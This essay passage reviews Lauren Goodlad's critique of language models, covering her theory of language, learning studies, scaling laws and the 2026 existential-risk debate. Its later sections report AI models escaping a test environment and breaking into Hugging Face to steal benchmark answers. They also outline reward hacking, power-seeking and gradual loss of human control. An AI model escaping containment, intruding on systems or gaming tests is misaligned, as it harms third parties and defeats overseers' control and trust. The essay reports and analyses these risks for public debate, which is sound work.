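But nobody trains on signifieds, because Saussure's signified is a concept, and concepts can't be transmitted directly. A child hears sounds while seeing, touching and wanting things, and forms the concepts herself. A learner's input therefore doesn't determine which concepts the learner forms. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this by training a model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. They could then read the positions of the discs from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to match. Othello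 is simpler than language, because its moves completely determine the board, while a sentence like "It's cold in here" doesn't determine the temperature. Still, the experiment shows that a system can build an internal representation of what marks are about from the marks alone.

The premise also describes fewer and fewer systems. Critical AI @ Rutgers notes in its teaching guide that the models behind chatbots now train on images as well as text, which connects the word "window" with the look of windows. Human ratings weakly reflect whether a reply gave someone what they wanted. Tool use goes further. If an engineer connects a model to a thermometer and a window motor, it can read 15°C, shut the window and check whether the room warms up. Its report that the room is cold then depends on the temperature.

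Goodlad has a reply that doesn't depend on Saussure. She describes making meaning as social, embodied and relational. The system with the thermometer doesn't shiver, and somebody else decided that 15°C was too cold. A system with no body and nothing at stake may have no desire to say anything, however many sensors it has. This argument is better than the one about signifiers, but it is very little help in predicting what such a system can do. Nearly everything a mathematical proof needs can be written down, which may be why the lack of a body did so little to hold back the AI proofs of autumn 2026.

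She also says in the interview that companies rely so heavily on data workers because the models lack understanding. That doesn't follow, because a model that understood every question could still answer unhelpfully, so developers would still want human ratings.

### Critics who start from the text or the reader

Perlow begins with poet friends who concede that LLMs can write poems but insist that the poems lack something. Perlow thinks it is a greater mistake to imagine that our own selves owe nothing to the mechanical side of language, since people also produce predictable sentences from sentences they have read. A scholar whom Robin Manley interviewed for the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas* complains that critics who begin with a sharp distinction between people and machines never examine language itself and keep assuming that its essence is reference or intent.

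Goodlad can accept much of this. When a man writes "Sorry for your loss" on a condolence card, he is using a stock phrase, as Perlow would expect, and he may have copied it from another card. But sending it is his own act, and the widow learns from it that he remembered her and took some trouble. She would learn less if she found out that his phone had sent the message automatically.

Klein, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, take a position between the two. Their first claim is "Models make words, but people make meaning", and they agree with Goodlad that a model's output has no intention behind it. But they also draw on Roland Barthes, who held that a text's meaning depends on the reader's interpretation rather than the author's intention. On that account, a chatbot's paragraph can mean quite a lot, because readers interpret it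 and because it reflects the culture that supplied the training text. This explains the shopping list better than Goodlad's theory does, but the condolence card less well.

The respondents to Goodlad in *Representations* include a linguistic anthropologist, experts in psychoanalysis and in the history of literary criticism, and a team of digital humanists whose theory of language models draws on the myth of Narcissus. Goodlad says in the University of California Press interview that several of the responses share her main points, including that language is not a dataset. The press and the journal's editors have offered to continue the discussion on the press's blog, possibly with technologists, and Goodlad welcomes this. People who build the models would probably challenge her premise about the signifier more strongly.

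Perlow's essay also challenges critics like Goodlad politically, though it doesn't name her. Perlow recalls that twenty years ago much of the American left cheered people who shared music files and mocked the record companies that sued. Now many of the same people want to enforce copyright against AI firms. Perlow calls this reactionary and asks how training a model differs in principle from reading books in a library and leaving with the knowledge. One difference is that the library reader doesn't then sell a competing product to a billion people. But Perlow doesn't side with the firms, and wants society to find better ways to value creative work than strengthening property rights. Goodlad's objection to enclosing the digital commons is compatible with that, but her complaint about "the looting of intellectual property" is harder to reconcile with it.

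### The blank page

At the start of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Winston Smith opens a diary and finds that he has forgotten what he meant to write. Goodlad uses the scene to introduce the "writing subject", her term for an active user of written language. Smith can barely fill this role, though most of Orwell's readers still can. Goodlad then describes opening Microsoft Word on 1 August 2025 to write the essay and finding Copilot on the blank page, a chatbot that Microsoft had added without her consent. She writes that the company was recruiting her for a different role, that of "a generative AI user".

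The comparison with Orwell is overdone, since Smith risks a labour camp, while a Word user can ignore the chatbot. Her point about the blank page is better, because writers often don't know what they think until they have drafted something, and Copilot offers help before they have. A student might begin an essay on *Middlemarch* believing that Dorothea marries Casaubon out of vanity. She may discover by writing the next three paragraphs that the novel doesn't support this, but she may never find out if a chatbot writes them for her.

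Goodlad's argument about education could hold even if her theory of language is wrong. A student who relies on a chatbot misses the same discovery as one who relies on a brilliant human ghostwriter, whether or not the chatbot understands *Middlemarch*. The argument does require evidence about how students learn.

The essay comes from a book in progress, *The Lifecycle of Writing Subjects: On the Futures of Human Poiesis*. The book's title adapts that of Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, in which people spend years raising digital creatures. According to *The Lifecycle of Writing Subjects*, a University of Virginia Library notice for one of her talks, the novella's humanlike AI is a technology that does not exist, but the story is useful for thinking about today's data-driven systems.

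### What the learning studies found

Critical AI @ Rutgers tells teachers that, according to Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2024), high-school students who learned mathematics with a chatbot suffered "substantial learning loss". The experiment tested two versions of a chatbot and found this loss with only one of them. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school took part in four practice sessions. The researchers randomly assigned classes to work with notes and textbooks only, with GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, or with a GPT-4 tutor that withheld the answers and gave hints teachers had helped to prepare. The chat window raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. Everyone then took an exam without AI. Students who had used the chat window scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while the tutor group did about as well as those who had practised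 without AI.

This supports Goodlad's fear of chatbots that hand over answers. But the researchers removed most of the harm by changing the chatbot's instructions, so the study is weak evidence against chatbots in teaching generally. It also gives little support for using them, because the tutor group's large advantage on the practice problems disappeared in the exam. The experiment covered one school and one subject, and the 2023 model got about half of the practice problems wrong.

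Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) at MIT asked 54 adults to write short essays while wearing caps that recorded their brains' electrical activity. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 had no help. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. The ChatGPT users also showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. Kosmyna and colleagues call the possible long-term harm "cognitive debt".

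The quoting result is striking but not very surprising, since people have trouble remembering text they didn't write. Weaker connectivity could just mean that the task was easier. Only 18 people returned for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote unaided and the unaided writers used ChatGPT. Nobody measured how well participants could write months later. The study fits Goodlad's idea of the writing subject, but it is too small to establish that chatbots damage students' ability to learn.

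Other experiments have found that AI can help students learn, so how teachers set up a chatbot seems to matter more than whether they use one. Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared a purpose-built AI tutor with active-learning classes for 194 physics students at Harvard, with each student trying both. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time, though the researchers tested them soon after the lessons.

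### Critical AI literacies

Goodlad was worried about chatbots in education before ChatGPT existed. In *To the Editor*, a 2021 letter to *PMLA*, she wrote that technology companies might dream of replacing schools with chatbots, and that if this happened it would be "because democracy failed". She and Anna Mills, who teaches writing at a community college, later wrote advice on adapting college writing to LLMs. Her longest-running effort is the Rutgers teaching guide, begun in 2023.

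The autumn 2025 version of the Critical AI @ Rutgers guide lists five literacies. Students should be able to tell the AI of science fiction from systems that exist, explain how generative AI works and what it costs, separate hype from useful information, distinguish chatbots from search engines, and recognise the appeal of a machine that talks like a person. The search-engine item is now the most out of date. Many chatbots search the web and link to pages, as Critical AI @ Rutgers partly concedes in a note, though the answer may not have come from those pages.

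The practical advice is more flexible than Goodlad's polemics might suggest. An introductory programming course might forbid chatbots while an advanced one allows them. For essays, the group recommends giving a large share of the marks to planning and less to perfect grammar. Students can compare an automated summary with the passages they found hardest. The group advises teachers not to trust AI detectors, which make mistakes and may be biased against non-native English speakers. It recommends that a teacher who suspects a student of using AI ask her how she wrote the piece.

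Critical AI @ Rutgers also publishes a guide for students, most recently updated in January 2026, and runs Design Justice Labs, a web platform with peer-reviewed teaching resources. It aims to have students approach new technologies as researchers rather than users. For instance, a class might ask a chatbot for 50 reference letters for men and 50 otherwise identical letters for women, and find the word "brilliant" in 20 of the men's letters and 10 of the women's. The gap would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18, so it would probably be real but could be small. Such an exercise addresses Offert and Dhaliwal's complaint about critics who judge a system by one output, and it teaches students some statistics.

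The group wants students to judge for themselves whether to use chatbots, but it gives them much more material on the harms than on where the tools work well. Students would need both to make an informed decision.

Goodlad led an institute on design justice and AI in Pretoria in 2024 with support from the Mellon Foundation, but she lost federal funding in April 2025 when her NEH grant was cancelled.

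Goodlad now criticizes the rush to adopt generative AI, which she calls "AI first and fast". The Franklin Humanities Institute's *Lauren Goodlad, "Teaching Critical AI Literacies"* (2026), which announces a September 2026 workshop at Duke, objects that many institutions adopt vague standards of "AI literacy" with little or no consultation of faculty. It describes an alternative that begins with the goals of particular courses. In the University of California Press interview, Goodlad accepts that chatbots may have a place in some auditing work, and in computer science once students have the core skills. She also says nobody should mock people who enjoy chatbots.

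The order matters in her computer science example, and the Turkish experiment gives this some support. Her claim that "AI first and fast" is "almost always a losing proposition" goes further than the evidence, because a college that quickly adopted a tutor like Harvard's might do well. It would still have to answer her other question about who made the decision.

Klein and colleagues share much of this programme, including the demand that subject experts help shape the tools used in their field. Goodlad concentrates on what teachers and the public should decide about products that companies have already built. Klein and colleagues also want humanities scholars to influence how researchers build models, and they recommend asking first whether a small model would be enough. One of their examples is an LLM that Underwood and collaborators are training only on nineteenth-century English writing,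 to run counterfactual experiments on the past. This model would seem to meet Goodlad's own condition for useful machine learning, which is good data that experts help to curate for a specific task.

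## AGI and existential risk: her position and the debate of autumn 2026

Goodlad has treated talk of AGI as hype since at least 2020, but she has rarely addressed human extinction directly. She worries most about the power of the companies that build the models, and that worry doesn't depend on whether the models ever become dangerous by themselves.

### From the pause letter to "Don't panic"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, during which outside experts would write shared safety protocols. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported that critics objected to its supporters' links with longtermism, a philosophy that gives great moral weight to people who may live in the far future. In May more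 than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google. According to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, critics responded that AI was already causing harm through biased algorithms, exploited labour and its use of resources.

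The pause letter's first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots" as evidence of risk. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors rejected the letter, replying that the harms came from what companies were already doing. Goodlad did not write the reply, although Bender is an associate editor of her journal.

Goodlad's own remarks from 2023 are brief. In their essay for Public Books, she and Samuel Baker wrote that "those who gush" over AI and "those who fear it" both keep comparing it with human thought, which it barely resembles. In her July slides, Goodlad told librarians "Don't panic. Educate yourself", though this advice could apply to worries about student essays as well as extinction. She mentions neither extinction nor a pause in her later essay on active language, or in the August 2026 interview with the University of California Press. Her remarks suggest she thinks fear of a superhuman machine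 starts from a bad comparison, but she does not set out a full argument against the risk in any of these sources.

### The scaling argument

Goodlad makes her argument about AGI briefly, in an endnote to the essay on active language. She writes that people in the industry forecast AGI by invoking "pseudo-scientific scaling 'laws'", formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and its training data. She argues that these forecasters treat the training set as though it were language, when it keeps only the words from live speech acts in which particular people with bodies and feelings addressed each other. This is her objection to data positivism, applied to forecasting. She implies, but doesn't state, that more data won't lead to human-level intelligence, because the added text would lack whatever the existing text lacks.

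"Pseudo-scientific" is too harsh for the laws themselves. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

L is the model's average penalty per token, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in its training data. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the penalty is about 1.94. Making both ten times larger takes about 100 times as much computing and lowers the penalty to 1.81, so the probability the model typically gives the correct next token rises from about 14% to 16%. The constant 1.69 remains at any scale because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. Such formulas can be tested. OpenAI used one to accurately forecast GPT-4's final penalty from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing.

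But the formula has no term for intelligence. Forecasting AGI from it also requires a claim about which abilities a model will have when its penalty reaches 1.81, and such claims have much weaker support than the formula does. Goodlad is right to be suspicious of them.

A bigger problem for her argument is that more data and more computing power explain only part of recent progress. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, in two years a developer could match today's model with one thirty-sixth of the computing power.

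This helps Goodlad against anyone who forecasts AGI by extending a trend line. It also weakens her reason for doubting AGI, because a model can now improve without more recorded speech. When developers train a model on mathematics problems and a program checks the answers, the model learns from its own attempts. Losing a speaker's tone and circumstances hardly affects whether a proof is correct.

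The strength of her case also depends much on what she means by AGI. Her theory of language bears directly on AGI if the term means understanding language as people do. But if it means doing most intellectual tasks as well as people, the theory gives little guidance, and the past year's results in mathematics and software count against her position.

### Ten to twenty men

"Permissionless innovation" is the principle that companies should be free to release a technology without prior approval, leaving governments to deal with any harm afterwards. Goodlad objects to it, drawing on the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued in 1983 that a new technology can introduce a new social contract under the guise of a technical update. Citizens may go along with the change without thinking about it, or accept it as inevitable. She also borrows David Golumbia's term "cyberlibertarianism" for the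 view that elected governments cannot, or should not, supervise digital technology.

Her example is the building of data centres. Goodlad quotes the antitrust writer Matthew Stoller's estimate that "between ten and twenty men" are leading this spending, and she notes that they have the Trump administration's approval and are exploring federal guarantees. If Washington guaranteed their borrowing, the public would carry part of the risk of a plan it had never voted on. Her language was sharper by August 2026, when she told the University of California Press that the most vocal of the "tech oligarchs" are authoritarians who seek to buy elections and control the media. This charge is much harder to check than the concentration of spending because she named none of them, and the heads of AI companies differ a good deal in their politics.

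Progress in algorithms may not ease this worry, even though a clever method spreads more easily than a data centre. Researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments, and the companies with the most chips can run the most.

This part of Goodlad's case fits awkwardly with her doubts about what the models can do, because the more she underestimates them, the more reason there is to worry about her ten to twenty men. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let it lapse. A company whose models could do most of its engineers' work would have less reason to listen when they protested.

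### The Hugging Face hack

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems. It could describe the attacker only as an autonomous agent framework running an unknown language model, according to a podcast from SuperDataScience. On 21 July OpenAI and Hugging Face published a joint post that identified the attacker as a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released that month, and a more capable OpenAI model that had not been released. No human directed the attack, but OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills and had made them less likely to refuse such work.

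The models broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the benchmark they were taking. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called it the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system designing and carrying out such an attack, and complained that few people seemed ready to face what it implied. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The damage seems to have been limited. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents gained permission to change a small set of code repositories, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it shipped.

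Goodlad discussed the hack in "Intromaxxing", her introduction to the October 2026 issue of *Critical AI*. The journal's 14 September announcement, *SNEAK PREVIEW* (2026), lists "the news cycle still surrounding the HuggingFace hack" among her subjects, along with the craze for "token-maxxing", or using AI models as much as possible. It doesn't give her argument. She is connected to the company through Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, whom Duke University Press lists on the journal's advisory board.

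Her earlier writing about permissionless innovation applies here. OpenAI decided to test models with weakened refusals, and the company that bore the consequences had no say in it. The hack also strengthens her argument for involving people earlier than engineers usually do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote, in a passage a reader quoted at Astral Codex Ten, that events moved too fast for people to respond, so Hugging Face had to use AI to keep up. People who can only correct a system once it is running may be too late, but somebody could have asked before the test what the models would be able to reach, and objected then.

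But the hack fits badly with the idea that the models are only mimics. They no doubt learned from the large amount security researchers have written about breaking into computers, but they still had to find a way through these particular systems.

### Harm without understanding

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (work on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Open Humanities (2026), in *It's the End of the World as We Know It*, called the figure "oddly specific", though it is rather vague, because it sets a minimum and no maximum. The newsletter added that Hinton did not think the estimate unreasonable.

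Spread evenly, a 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year. Most homeowners insure against fire, which is less likely than that. However, Hubinger's number is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement, because there are no records of extinctions caused by AI comparable to the records insurers have of millions of houses. He works closely with AI systems, which gives him knowledge that outsiders lack but may also make him overrate the technology's importance.

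The argument behind such estimates does not require a machine that understands or wants things as people do. A chess program, for example, can beat a person without any desire to win in Goodlad's sense. Suppose an honest attempt at a test succeeds 30% of the time and copying the answers nearly always works. If developers reward only the score, training will favour copying. Access, money and freedom from interruption are useful for many tasks, so a capable system may go after them too unless its developers find a way to prevent it. As systems improve, they find more ways to reach a goal that nobody thought to block.

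For this reason her theory of language doesn't answer the argument, even if it is entirely right. The failure of any particular AGI forecast doesn't answer it either. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell says in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* that the case "isn't about imminence".

Stealing test answers is still a long way from killing everyone. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reports that the policy analyst Samuel Hammond distinguishes an AI that misbehaves, as OpenAI's models did, from a rogue AI that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by Blake Richards and colleagues, accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence may arrive, but points to checkpoints on any path from there to extinction. A machine would need power stations and chip factories to outlast humanity,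 for example, but people run those, and we would probably see it taking control of them.

Checkpoints help only if somebody is watching and can still act, and they work less well against a slow loss of control. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) argues that AI could disempower humanity gradually as well as suddenly. A ministry might let a model draft its rules because that is cheaper, then let it assess the results, and eventually no official could do either job. Each step would look like a routine purchase. This is close to Winner's sleepwalking, a danger Goodlad already writes about.

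The same contributor thinks extinction more likely than not and says that every other effort is meaningless if it happens. The second claim alone would put any extinction threat first, however remote, so the argument depends heavily on the probability. The case for making extinction a leading priority is very strong if the probability is 10%, but if it is one in a million, the data workers in Kenya have a better claim on legislators' time.

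### Do the warnings feed the hype?

Several writers with views close to Goodlad's think the warnings are good for business. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes AGI's promised effects on society as central to the companies' pitch to investors. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* summarises an essay by the digital humanist James O'Sullivan, who observes that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are the people building it. He fears that once people accept AGI as inevitable, they will stop asking whether anyone should build it. Bareis and Ackerl argue that the story of catastrophic AI is already influencing policy, and cite a September 2023 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement. The Open Humanities newsletter noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both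 preparing to sell shares when the news was covering Hubinger's estimate and a call for a slowdown from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Goodlad makes a related claim in the University of California Press interview, that the companies depend on an "air of inevitability", though there she is talking about their promises rather than their warnings.

A company's motive for a warning is a reason to check it, not evidence that it is false. *Can Humanity Survive AI*, a 2024 article in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, quotes Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Meta, dismissing the danger: "If it's dangerous, we won't build it." Meta had as much to gain from AI as its rivals, so commercial interest cannot explain why some insiders warn and others reassure. Hinton gave his warnings after leaving Google. Hugging Face reported the hack before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible,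 so the report is hard to explain as marketing for OpenAI.

O'Sullivan's point about who decides still holds. Even if the warnings are right, giving them doesn't entitle anyone to decide what happens next. Investors may also hear "our product could end the world" as a claim about the product's power, whatever the speaker intended.

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, argue that critics also reinforce the companies' hype and power when they protest against "AI" as though it were a single agent, because the word has no coherent referent. To avoid this, Goodlad's journal asks contributors to discuss specific technologies. In the Hugging Face case, for example, a legislator would learn much more from "OpenAI ran two models with reduced refusals and they got out" than from "AI attacked a company".

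### Common ground on oversight

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson once joked that researchers in AI ethics and AI safety "despise each other", and Häggström (2024) found more truth in the joke than he would have liked. Yet some of their work overlaps. *A response to the Richards et al*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that being able to see how a model arrives at its answers would help researchers deal with both the falsehoods it produces now and the dangers of later systems.

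Goodlad and AI safety advocates agree most clearly on outside oversight. She wants democratic governments to supervise the technology, and most of the advocates interviewed for *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* want stronger regulation. Helen Toner (2026), who directs a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, wrote in *Fortune* that the Hugging Face hack was only a matter of time and exposed a huge blind spot in AI policy. In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed a bill that would make developers publish safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use), report critical incidents and submit to audits, as Astral Codex Ten reports.

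People who agree on having auditors can still disagree about what the auditors should look for. A safety auditor might approve a model because it cannot escape its test environment, even though its developer took the training data without consent and paid the data workers badly. Goodlad would want auditors to check consent and pay too, and she would want teachers, workers and the public to help decide what auditors examine. Some safety measures could make her main worry worse. If a government allowed only a few approved companies to train powerful models, it might reduce the risk of an accident but also protect those companies from competition.

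The bill carries a similar risk, because Obernolte and Trahan have repeatedly proposed federal AI laws that would override state laws. Depending on the final wording, Congress could secure audits of the most powerful models but remove state rules on facial recognition or hiring software, technologies whose harms Goodlad says Americans already resent.
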